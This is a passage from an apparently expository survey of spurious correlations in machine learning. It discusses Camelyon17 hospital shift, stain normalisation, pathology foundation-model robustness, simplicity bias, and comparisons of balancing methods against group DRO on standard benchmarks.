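An experiment on the older CAMELYON16 slides, which come from two hospitals, shows the difference it makes when hospital is correlated with tumour. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to separate tumour from normal patches, using features from nine networks pretrained on pathology images. Each training set had 30,000 patches, half of them tumour. Only the share of tumour patches at each hospital changed, from 50% at both to 67% and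 33%, 83% and 17%, and finally 100% and 0%. The test set was always the reverse of the most extreme case, with only normal patches from the first hospital and only tumour patches from the second.

With the even mix, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy was significantly lower with an 83% to 17% mix, and it fell below chance when the hospital predicted the label perfectly. The test data stayed the same, so the planted correlation caused the drop. Classifiers fail in the same way on Waterbirds. Camelyon17 contains only the even mix, so the hospital itself does not help a network trained on it predict cancer.

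Camelyon17 still belongs with the other datasets because the colour rule also relies on a spurious feature. Researchers also use the dataset to test the same training methods. However, groups are of little use here because hospital and label are not correlated. The three training hospitals and two labels make six groups, but none is a minority group in the usual sense of one that breaks a correlation.

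### Baseline results

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch with four methods. Two of them, IRM and group DRO, were mentioned earlier. Here, each hospital was an environment for IRM and a group for group DRO. CORAL penalises differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of the network's features. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds, which determine settings such as the network's starting weights. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over these runs.

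| Method | Training hospitals, validation patches | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% ± 5.2 | 84.9% ± 3.1 | 70.3% ± 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 93.7% ± 5.2 | 85.5% ± 2.2 | 68.4% ± 7.3 |
| IRM | 91.6% ± 7.7 | 86.2% ± 1.4 | 64.2% ± 8.1 |
| CORAL | 95.4% ± 3.6 | 86.2% ± 1.4 | 59.5% ± 7.7 |

ERM's accuracy is 23 points lower on the fifth hospital than on the training hospitals, and none of the other methods does better on the fifth. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the three training hospitals but not against a new hospital. When Koh and colleagues tuned IRM and CORAL on the fourth hospital, the weakest penalties they tried performed best.

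The first column probably overstates the performance of all four methods. Its patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area, so many of them show tissue that also appears in the training data. The 23-point gap therefore reflects a change of slides as well as a change of hospital.

Koh and colleagues also tested whether the fifth hospital's patches are simply harder to classify. They moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. That slide held about 5,000 patches, which were about 6% of the hospital's patches and less than 2% of the training data. Adding it raised ERM's accuracy on the other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%, so difficulty alone does not explain the original errors.

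*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* reports a more recent ERM run that used a similar training procedure. The network reached 96.6% on the in-distribution validation set, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. It was selected by its accuracy at the training hospitals, so the fourth hospital did not affect the choice.

### What the spread between seeds does to comparisons

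The ten ERM runs used the same settings and the same test patches, yet their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The uncertainty in the difference between two methods depends on both spreads, s₁ and s₂, and on the number of runs n of each:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{n}}$$

CORAL is 10.8 points below ERM (standard error 3.2), a clear difference. IRM is 6.1 points below ERM (standard error 3.3), which is borderline. The 1.9-point gap between group DRO and ERM (standard error 3.1) could easily be due to chance.

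Such comparisons would be much less reliable with fewer runs. If two equally good methods both had a standard deviation of 7 points in accuracy, their averages over three runs each would differ by more than 5 points about 38% of the time, compared with about 11% for ten runs each. Each method would need about 44 runs for a true gain of 3 points to equal two standard errors. Reporting only the best run is even worse, since the best of ten ERM runs would be expected to score about 80%. For these reasons, Koh and colleagues require ten seeds for entries on the Camelyon17 leaderboard, compared with three for the other WILDS datasets.

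Koh and colleagues found that some networks do well at every hospital but cannot be reliably identified using the training and validation sets. Accuracy varied much less between seeds at the fourth hospital than at the fifth, partly because the researchers stopped training each network when it did best at the fourth. The order of the methods also reverses between the two hospitals. IRM and CORAL have the highest averages at the fourth and the lowest at the fifth, though the differences at the fourth are only about a point.

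Running more seeds reduces the noise from training, but the test set still has only ten slides, all from one hospital. ERM's accuracy differs by 15 points between the two held-out hospitals, more than the gap between any two methods at either of them. The most accurate method at the test hospital might therefore not be the most accurate at another.

### Stain variation and its remedies

Laboratories use different staining procedures and fluids, and hospitals use different scanners. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals used the same type of scanner and the other two each used a different one. The effect is visible in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), which shows Camelyon samples of the same kind of tissue side by side. The samples from Utrecht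 are markedly more purple than those from Radboud, a hospital in Nijmegen. Patients and cancer subtypes can also vary between hospitals, but earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues found that staining was the main source of variation in these slides.

*Stain normalisation* recolours every image to match a reference. In Reinhard's method, each colour channel of an image gets the reference's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

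$$x'=\mu_{\text{ref}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_{\text{image}}}\,(x-\mu_{\text{image}})$$

This would remove the extra 25 points of purple in the invented example. But if the statistics come from a single patch, a patch full of tumour ends up with the same average colour as a patch full of normal tissue, which also removes some of the real evidence of tumour. Macenko's method instead estimates how much of each stain each pixel contains and redraws the image with standard stain colours.

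Kömen and colleagues tested both methods. Before normalisation, a linear classifier could identify the hospital of a CAMELYON16 patch almost perfectly from the pretrained features. After normalisation, its accuracy was still above 97% for most networks. Simpler classifiers that compare distances between features lost more accuracy, so normalisation probably removes the most obvious differences between hospitals but leaves subtler ones. Normalisation also improved tumour classification when hospital and label were correlated, but when the correlation was perfect, the classifiers still did worse than guessing.

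*Colour augmentation* randomly varies the colours of the training images, but not the test images, so that no exact shade is a reliable cue. Koh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tellez and colleagues in which augmentation designed for stains closed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals on a dataset made from the same slides. This is the most encouraging result for a remedy aimed at staining, although that dataset was split differently, with one hospital for training and the rest for testing.

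Colour-specific techniques could solve much of the problem without a better general-purpose training method, so the WILDS leaderboard has two tracks. One bans these techniques, along with pretrained networks, and the other allows both.

Pretraining makes a large difference even when the images are unrelated to medicine. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. With standard training, DenseNet-121 scored 86.8% on the Camelyon17 test set, about 16 points above the from-scratch baseline, and three transformer networks scored between 80.5% and 82.7%.

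General-purpose augmentation gave mixed results in the same experiments. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, reached 88.3%. This is 1.5 points above ordinary training, but the Camelyon17 results are reported without the spread across seeds, so the gain may be due to chance. AugMix, which combines several random distortions of an image, scored 71.0%, although it was the best method on artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images. Distortions evidently need to resemble the differences between hospitals to help on Camelyon17.

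Mixup clearly improved how well the network's confidence matched its accuracy. At the test hospital, the two differed by an average of 12.2 points for the ordinary network and 2.6 for the one trained with Mixup. This matters in medicine because a doctor may rely on the confidence to decide which results to check.

### Pathology foundation models

A pathology *foundation model* is a large network pretrained on many slides without tumour labels, whose features other researchers can use for their own tasks. Although the slides come from many hospitals, Kömen and colleagues found that the features still reflected differences in staining in all nine networks they tested. The newer, better-performing networks generally carried stronger traces of the hospital. In their CAMELYON16 comparisons, a tumour patch's features were about as far from those of tumour patches from the other hospital as from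 those of normal patches from its own hospital.

A simple measure of this problem comes from de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. For each patch i, their *robustness index* looks at the k patches with the most similar features. It counts how many share the patch's biological class y and how many share its medical centre c, then divides one total by the other:

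$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1(c_j=c_i)}$$

A value above 1 means that a patch's nearest neighbours share its tissue type more often than its hospital. With k = 50 and patches of five cancer types from five centres, Virchow2 was the only one of ten models to exceed 1, scoring 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a linear classifier using its features identified the medical centre 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83%.

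When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 features got the cancer type wrong, the closest patches of the wrongly predicted type came from the same centre as the test patch in more than 95% of cases. If the features had ignored the centre, this would have happened about 20% of the time.

Those patches came from a different collection, but the later PathoROB benchmark includes Camelyon slides. Its three datasets cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Kömen, de Jong and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), and the paper's 2026 journal version reports robustness deficits in all 20 models tested. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises their scores as ranging from 0.463 to 0.877, on a version of the index with a different scale.

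Models trained on more data tended to score higher on PathoROB. This is compatible with the earlier finding that newer models carry stronger traces of the hospital, because a linear classifier can find those traces easily even if they don't dominate the distances between patches. Stain normalisation and a correction to the features, even when combined, did not eliminate the drop in accuracy between centres.

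Further training can make models more robust. Contrastive training does this by making the features of matching images more alike and those of other images less alike. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that its method raised the average robustness index of every model it tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, with the largest gains on the Camelyon data. Most of the models ended up near 0.9, and how well their features separated biological classes changed comparatively little. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained only a small add-on to a foundation model, using strong image augmentation, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in its features.

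None of these indices measures tumour detection at a new hospital, and the classifiers that exceeded 90% on the evenly mixed CAMELYON16 data had seen both hospitals in training. The results show that features can identify the hospital almost perfectly and still support accurate tumour classification, as long as the hospital does not predict the label. At an unfamiliar hospital, the features of tumour and normal tissue may both shift, as in the purple example, so that the boundary learned in training no longer separates them.

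Foundation models' test scores on Camelyon17 also need to be compared separately from those of baselines trained from scratch. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* uses the official split with features from Phikon, an earlier version of Phikon-v2, and states that its results are not meant as a standard leaderboard entry because of the outside pretraining. A model's pretraining slides are also worth checking, because the original Camelyon17 collection has another 950 slides from the same five hospitals, without tumour annotations. A model pretrained on them would already have been exposed to the test hospital's staining.

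## Why spurious features tend to be simpler than the intended ones

The usual explanation for failures on these datasets is that networks learn whatever is easiest, and that the misleading cue is easier than the task. The colour of a digit takes less computation than its shape, and a forest fills more of the picture than the bird in front of it. This explanation combines three claims that need separate evidence:

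- Features that accompany a label by accident tend to be simpler than the feature people want the network to use.
- When several features predict the label, networks rely on the simple ones. This tendency is called *simplicity bias*.
- Researchers turn a correlation into a benchmark only if networks fail on it, which favours cues that are easy to learn.

Simplicity bias has the best evidence, much of it from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). That paper presents the idea that spurious features are simple only as a hypothesis. Researchers in 2026 still tend to assume it is true. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues include simplicity in their description of a spurious feature, and Holstege and colleagues take the idea from earlier work.

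### What counts as simple

There is no agreed definition of a simple feature. These are some of the measures in use:

| Measure | A feature is simpler if |
|---|---|
| Number of linear pieces | Fewer straight cuts separate the classes |
| Variance | It varies more across the data |
| Readability before training | A linear classifier can read it from an untrained network |
| Learning speed | The network learns it earlier in training |

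Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. If the feature is a single number and the label is positive whenever that number is above zero, one piece is enough, a cut at zero. If positive and negative examples instead alternate in five bands along the line, separating them takes four cuts.

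Holstege and colleagues use variance, which suits linear classifiers. For a classifier with weights w and data with covariance matrix Σ, they measure simplicity by

$$\mathrm{rq}(w)=\frac{w^\top\Sigma\,w}{w^\top w}$$

The value is high when the weights point in directions along which the data vary a lot.

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how quickly networks learn it. They expect networks to quickly learn features that vary little, such as balls that are always white. This measure is practical but risks being circular, because if "simple" means "learned early", networks learn simple features early by definition. The other measures avoid this, because predictions based on them could turn out to be wrong.

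A feature's simplicity also depends on the other feature in the dataset. Handwritten digits are the harder feature in Colored MNIST but the easy one in a dataset by Shah and colleagues.

The lack of a general definition of a feature has limited the evidence for simplicity bias. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic images, such as coloured digits, because their features are easier to define. They rigorously define the bias and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

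### Networks that ignore the harder feature

Shah and colleagues built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but need different numbers of cuts. In one dataset, each example has 50 numbers. The first needs a single cut, and each of the other 49 has five alternating bands. They then rotated the data at random so that no input column corresponded to a single feature.

Shuffling one set of features across the test examples shows which features a trained network used, because it breaks the link between those features and the label and leaves everything else alone. Shuffling the simple, one-cut feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the banded features together changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The result held for three types of network, and one simple feature was enough to keep them from using 249 banded ones. Networks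 trained without the simple feature used the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the banded features were not too hard to learn.

Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They stacked a handwritten digit and a small photograph in each image, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks classified the images by the digit alone, and shuffling the photographs had no effect. GoogLeNet, one of the four, was 95.4% accurate when it had to tell cars from trucks without the digits.

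The features in those experiments were all equally or nearly equally predictive. In a harder test, the one-cut feature was right only 95% of the time, while dozens of other features, each with seven bands, were right 100% of the time. Shah and colleagues trained six small networks after searching over learning rates and other settings. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to 50% when they shuffled the one-cut feature, which shows that the networks had ignored the others.

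However, their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the one-cut feature alone allows, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions.

Shah and colleagues also study a simplified dataset in which one feature separates the classes with a single cut and another separates them into three bands. They prove that gradient descent leads a one-hidden-layer network to rely on the single-cut feature, while the weights on the banded feature barely change from their random starting values. This happens even if the banded feature leaves a much wider gap between the classes, which would make it the safer choice.

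Two common remedies still produced classifiers that ignored the harder features in these datasets. One averages several independently trained networks, and the other, *adversarial training*, trains a network on inputs altered to fool it. Shah and colleagues add that their search over settings does not prove that gradient descent always has this problem.

Simplicity bias is not always this extreme. In the low-noise runs on Colored MNIST, ERM learned shape even though colour was simpler. The bias seems to depend partly on how much simpler one feature is than the other. Digit shape is probably not much harder to learn than colour, whereas seven alternating bands hidden by a random rotation are much harder to learn than a single cut.

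A network can also treat groups unequally without any shortcut in the data. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can be harmful even with balanced data if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

### Predictivity and availability

Which feature a network uses depends on how often the feature predicts the correct label and how easy it is to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these *predictivity* and *availability* and vary them separately.

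Each of their synthetic examples contains an intended and a spurious feature, both noisy numbers whose sign correlates with the label. The researchers embed the two in an input of 100 numbers. They can make a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger constant, which they call amplification, or less available by passing it through layers of a random network, which a classifier then has to undo.

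Some use of the spurious feature is reasonable, since it does carry information. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the statistically optimal classifier and define *shortcut bias* as the difference in reliance:

$$\text{bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{network}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}$$

In one of their settings, the intended feature is right 90% of the time and the spurious one 85%. Given the correlation they chose between the two, the optimal classifier gives the intended feature about two and a half times as much weight. Multiplying the spurious feature by 64 does not change how much the optimal classifier relies on each feature, because it can shrink the spurious feature's weight to compensate. The trained networks nevertheless had a clear bias towards the spurious feature. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units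 than in linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also analyse very wide two-layer networks mathematically. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, which grows with predictivity. For networks with ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, the difference in sensitivity to the spurious feature (s) and the intended one (c) has the same sign as

$$a_s^2\mu_s^2-a_c^2\mu_c^2$$

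The feature with the larger product of availability and predictivity therefore has more influence. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. On this formula, amplifying the less predictive feature by a factor of more than 1.24 gives it the greater influence. The formula gives only the direction of the effect, and its derivation rests on several approximations. For linear networks, the difference is always zero.

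Enlarging a feature in an image can have the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on images of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was the less reliable cue. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the object in front of it, which may be one reason backgrounds mislead networks.

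They then returned to Waterbirds, where they fixed the predictivity of the bird at 99%, varied that of the background, and compared accuracy on test images where the two agreed with accuracy on images where they conflicted. As the background became more predictive, the accuracy gap grew far more than it would for an optimal classifier. A simplified calculation shows why this growth is excessive. If the bird is right 99% of the time, the background is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the bird is five times as likely as the background to be right when the two conflict.

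That result shows only that something besides predictivity affects which feature networks rely on. Changes to the images give more direct evidence. Accuracy on the conflicting images rose when Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds or removed patches of the background or its colour. Adding noise to the background and changing its fine detail also affected how much the networks relied on it. Networks pretrained on ImageNet behaved similarly. Both the size and the colour of the background therefore seem to contribute to the failures on Waterbirds.

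Their CelebA experiment is less relevant to the benchmark because they used "Attractive" as the label and "Smiling" as the spurious attribute. It supports their general account but does not show that gender is more available than hair colour. If anything, hair colour should be easier to compute, since gender depends on many parts of a face.

### How a less reliable cue can win

Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were nearly unbiased, but Holstege and colleagues found that linear classifiers favour features with high variance. The difference probably comes from the data. The inputs in the Hermann study contained only two features, while those in the Holstege study also contained many random noise coordinates, which a classifier can use to memorise individual examples.

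Holstege and colleagues analyse the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weights of all the classifiers that get every training example right by a fixed margin:

$$\min_w\;\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,w^\top x_i\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

Gradient descent approaches this solution when it minimises the standard logistic loss and a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly.

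A small invented example shows how a less reliable cue can win under this rule. There are 100 training images, each with the label +1 or −1 and three kinds of coordinate:

- The intended coordinate equals the label and is always right.
- The spurious coordinate is +5 or −5. Its sign matches the label for 90 images and conflicts with it for 10.
- Each image has a private coordinate with the value 10, which is zero for every other image. It stands for accidental details by which a large network could recognise that photograph.

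Let c be the amount that the intended coordinate adds to the score for the correct label, and let s be the amount that the spurious coordinate adds when it is right. The 90 ordinary images then get c + s from the two cues, and the 10 exceptions get c − s. Private coordinates have to supply whatever is missing from the required margin of 1. Adding an amount t through a coordinate of size r takes a weight of t/r, so the total to minimise is

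$$\|w\|^2=c^2+\frac{s^2}{25}+90\cdot\frac{(1-c-s)^2}{100}+10\cdot\frac{(1-c+s)^2}{100}$$

The minimum is at c = 5/18 and s = 5/9, so the spurious cue has twice the influence of the intended one. The classifier gives no weight to a new image's private coordinate, which it has never seen, so the image's score depends only on the two cues. The top row of the table shows the result, and the other rows each change one condition. A positive score means a correct answer.

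| Version | Intended cue (c) | Spurious cue (s) | New ordinary image | New exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious cue 5 times as large, private coordinates | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| Both cues the same size, private coordinates | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Spurious cue 5 times as large, no private coordinates | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first version, the classifier gets all 100 training images and every new ordinary image right but every new exception wrong, even though the data contain a perfect cue.

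The spurious cue causes errors here only if it is larger than the intended cue and the classifier can memorise exceptions. Without private coordinates, the classifier can't memorise the exceptions, so it must use the intended cue to get them right. If the cues are equal in size, memorisation gives the spurious cue some influence, but not enough to cause errors. If the spurious cue is larger and memorisation is possible, using that cue and memorising the ten exceptions requires smaller weights than using the intended cue. With fewer exceptions, memorisation would require even smaller weights.

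This explanation requires only that the model can use the cue with small weights and has room to memorise, so it doesn't need a complicated notion of simplicity. Holstege and colleagues use a similar dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues had studied in a separate 2020 paper, and build on an analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues. Earlier work on that dataset had shown that if the spurious feature's scale is large enough, the classifier relies on it and uses noise to fit the exceptions. Similarly, ERM on Waterbirds fitted every training image but failed on many new exceptions.

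Models can also fail without memorising. With a strong penalty on the weights, a model trained with ERM on Waterbirds misclassified most of its worst group even on the training data.

Whitening, the remedy that Holstege and colleagues propose, helps because the max-margin rule charges less for using high-variance directions. In terms of the whitened coordinates v, with λ_k as the variance along direction k, it minimises

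$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

After whitening, every λ_k is 1 and the discount disappears. Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on 1,000 simulated examples in which the spurious feature was five times as large as the intended one and right 90% of the time. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on every group when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and it still did much better than ERM when there were more. Their theorem implies that, at these settings, the intended feature would have about 46 times the influence of the spurious one in very large datasets with more noise coordinates than examples.

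### Which feature the network learns first

Networks do not learn all features at once, and learning one can slow the learning of another. According to Joshi and colleagues, if a network learns a spurious feature first, it already classifies most training examples correctly, so little error remains to make it learn the intended feature.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate for the logistic loss, under which an example influences the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. At the start of training, p is about 0.5 for every image. Suppose the network then learns a background rule that is right 95% of the time, and becomes 95% confident in it. The ordinary images now have a p of 0.95 and the exceptions a p of 0.05. The average push towards the intended feature is

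$$0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.95=0.095$$

It started at 0.5, so about four-fifths of it is gone. Half of what remains comes from the exceptions, which are only 5% of the images. The network can still learn the intended feature, but more slowly.

In Waterbirds, the background is easier to learn than the birds. A model trained with ERM relied on the background after one pass through the training images and learned to use the birds only later.

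Creager and colleagues took advantage of this order by giving EIIL a reference model trained for a single pass through the data. EIIL then reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO. Reference models trained for longer gave worse results, though they do not say by how much. They suspect that accuracy differs most between the groups early in training, which gives EIIL a stronger signal.

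Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when a network learns the spurious feature more slowly. Their dataset, SpuCoSun, has four classes of scene: recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure. An image generator added an object, the spurious feature, to each picture. In the fast version, the object that goes with recreational scenes is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball. The other classes have similar sets of objects, and the two versions are otherwise identical. The expected object appears in 98.5% of the training images of each class.

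The table gives worst-group accuracy for some of the methods compared. Just Train Twice, SPARE and EIIL use an ordinary network to help infer the groups, while group balancing and group DRO are given them.

| Method | Fast spurious feature | Slow spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% ± 3.5 | 29.3% ± 1.4 |
| Just train twice | 63.5% ± 0.3 | 55.8% ± 1.1 |
| Spare | 66.3% ± 1.6 | 62.2% ± 1.4 |
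| EIIL | 64.4% ± 3.2 | 65.9% ± 1.3 |
| Group balancing | 64.4% ± 1.5 | 69.9% ± 0.6 |
| Group DRO | 64.7% ± 1.8 | 65.5% ± 2.3 |

ERM did worse with the fast feature, although both features predict the class equally well. This is good evidence for simplicity bias because only the variety of the objects changed.

Methods that infer groups generally did worse with the slow feature. Just train twice lost almost 8 points and Spare about 4. These methods rely on the network's early predictions following the spurious feature. When the network learns that feature more slowly, its early predictions depend partly on the scene, and the methods wrongly place more of the minority images with the majority. EIIL did not lose accuracy, but it was 4 points behind group balancing on the slow version, whereas the two had tied on the fast one. Each group has only about 250 test images, so differences of a point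 or two mean little.

"Slow" is also relative here. Joshi and colleagues made sure that networks learned both kinds of object faster than the scene, because otherwise ERM would not have failed. The experiment compares a very easy cue with a fairly easy one and does not test cues that are harder than the task.

### Intended features that the network has already learned

A network that gives wrong answers on exceptions to the spurious correlation may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced DFR, a method that retrains only the network's last layer, and its success on Waterbirds suggests this.

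Joshi and colleagues ran DFR on five image datasets. The table compares DFR's worst-group accuracy with that of ERM and of group balancing, which trains the whole network on balanced groups. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals are newer datasets with eight groups each.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR (last layer only) | Group balancing (whole network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.1% | 90.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 78.7% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
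| UrbanCars | 56.8% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 39.0% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| SpuCoSun, slow version | 29.3% | 67.3% | 69.9% |

Retraining one layer brought the networks within about 3 points of group balancing on every dataset, and slightly above it on two. The features from ordinary training were therefore nearly as useful as those from training on balanced groups, and most of ERM's failure came from how the last layer combined them. (ERM's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are unusually high, probably because Joshi and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.)

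This seems to contradict Shah and colleagues, whose networks did not use the harder features at all. But they measured the networks' outputs, which may not depend on a feature even when earlier layers compute it. Their simple cue was also often perfectly predictive, so once a network had learned it, there were no exceptions from which to learn anything else.

Pretraining may matter even more. Joshi and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet or, for SpuCoSun and SpuCoAnimals, on the images and captions used for CLIP. ImageNet contains so many birds that they took the birds in SpuCoAnimals from it. A network pretrained on ImageNet can probably recognise birds before it is trained on Waterbirds. The success of DFR therefore shows that the finished network contains the intended feature, but not that the network learned it from the biased data.

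Retraining the last layer does not always work, as the small gain from DFR on MultiNLI showed. Holstege and colleagues call such methods "remarkably effective" but cite two studies that found them insufficient in some cases. If the earlier layers have not separated two features, a new last layer cannot separate them.

### How benchmarks come to contain simple cues

Some spurious features are harder to learn than the intended one. A network trained on data with such a feature will usually learn the intended feature first, and the spurious one then does little to improve its predictions. The network will perform about equally well whether or not the spurious feature is present, so nobody will notice a failure or build a benchmark around it.

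This selection is often deliberate. Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST so that ERM would fail, and *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* makes failure on some groups a condition for a valid benchmark. This is sensible, because a dataset on which every method succeeds cannot be used to rank them. But it also means that we can learn very little about accidental cues in general from a collection of benchmarks. Even if only one cue in ten were easier to learn than the intended feature, a search for failures would find mostly easy cues.

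A cue does not have to be simple in every sense to be selected, though. Gender in CelebA is hardly simpler than hair colour, and the rarity of blond hair explains part of the models' failure on that dataset. Hospital staining in Camelyon17 is also a doubtful example of a simple cue, since the hospital does not predict the label by itself. Negation words in MultiNLI are very easy to detect, but they are too rare for a model to do the task with them alone.

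The claim that spurious features are simpler than intended ones also has a more basic problem. In any pair of correlated features, either could be the task and the other the cue. If the cue is the simpler feature in one arrangement, the cue is the more complex one when the roles are swapped. Spurious features can therefore be simpler on average only because of how people choose tasks.

People train large networks for problems that simple rules cannot solve, such as recognising a species or judging whether a comment is abusive, so they tend to choose intended features that are complex. Spurious features are not chosen this way, because they only happen to accompany the answer. It is therefore plausible that most spurious features are simpler than the intended ones, even outside benchmarks, but this argument rests on how people choose problems, not on a measurement of the features.

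Whether the background or the object is easier to learn depends on the task. In Waterbirds, the bird is the intended feature and the background is spurious. A broad distinction between land and water is easier to learn than the difference between 200 species of bird sorted into two classes. SpuCoSun reverses these roles, and there a golf ball is easier to learn than the many kinds of place that count as recreational.

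CelebA would allow a fairer test than the existing benchmarks. Its 40 attributes form 780 pairs, and researchers could take every strongly correlated pair, whether or not it was known to mislead networks. They could measure how quickly a network learns each attribute by itself, then train on each pair twice, swapping the label and the cue. If simplicity bias is the main cause of failure, networks should fail mostly when the faster attribute is the cue. Class sizes would need to be equal in both runs, because a rare label could produce the same result.

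## Where the seven benchmarks agree and differ

The seven datasets differ in where the misleading correlation came from, how the test exposes it, and how well the cue alone predicts the label. The last two columns give accuracy on the training data.

| Dataset | Intended feature | Spurious feature | Origin of the correlation | Test design | Spurious-only rule | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
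| Colored MNIST | Digit shape | Colour | Planted | Correlation reversed | 85% | 50% |
| Adult-Confounded | Education and other facts that bear on income | Sex and race | Found, then strengthened | Correlation reversed | 94% | About 65% |
| Waterbirds | Bird | Background | Planted | Worst of 4 groups | 95% | 77% |
| CelebA | Hair colour | Signs of gender | Found | Worst of 4 groups | 85% | 85% |
| MultiNLI | How the meanings of two sentences relate | Negation words | Found | Worst of 6 groups | 38% | 33% |
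| CivilComments | Meaning and tone | Mentions of identity groups | Found | Worst of 16 groups | 89% | 89% |
| Camelyon17 | Shape and arrangement of cells | Stain colour and texture | Found | New hospital | 50% | 50% |

(The rule for Camelyon17 uses the hospital, because nobody recorded the staining. The 65% for Adult-Confounded reflects the fact that about two-thirds of the records are of men.)

The spurious cue predicts the label far better than guessing only in the three datasets whose makers planted or strengthened it. In the other four, it improves on guessing by five points or not at all. ERM still does badly on all seven, so the failures have different causes. A rare label explains part of the failure on CelebA and CivilComments, and an unfamiliar hospital explains much of it on Camelyon17.

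### Simple balancing against elaborate methods

Idrissi and colleagues tested how far imbalance alone explains the results on CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They observed that the datasets with very small groups also tend to have a rare class, such as blond people, waterbirds or toxic comments. If imbalance is the main problem, balancing the data should work about as well as a specialised training method.

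They tried two ways of doing that. *Subsampling* discards examples until all classes, or all groups, are as small as the smallest. *Reweighting* keeps every example but draws from each class or group with equal probability. Each method got 50 random combinations of settings, and the researchers ran every combination five times. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
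|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just train twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting classes | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Subsampling classes | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
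| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, Group DRO averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for subsampling groups. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too severe for MultiNLI, where negation words affect only a small share of the pairs and subsampling discards most of the data.

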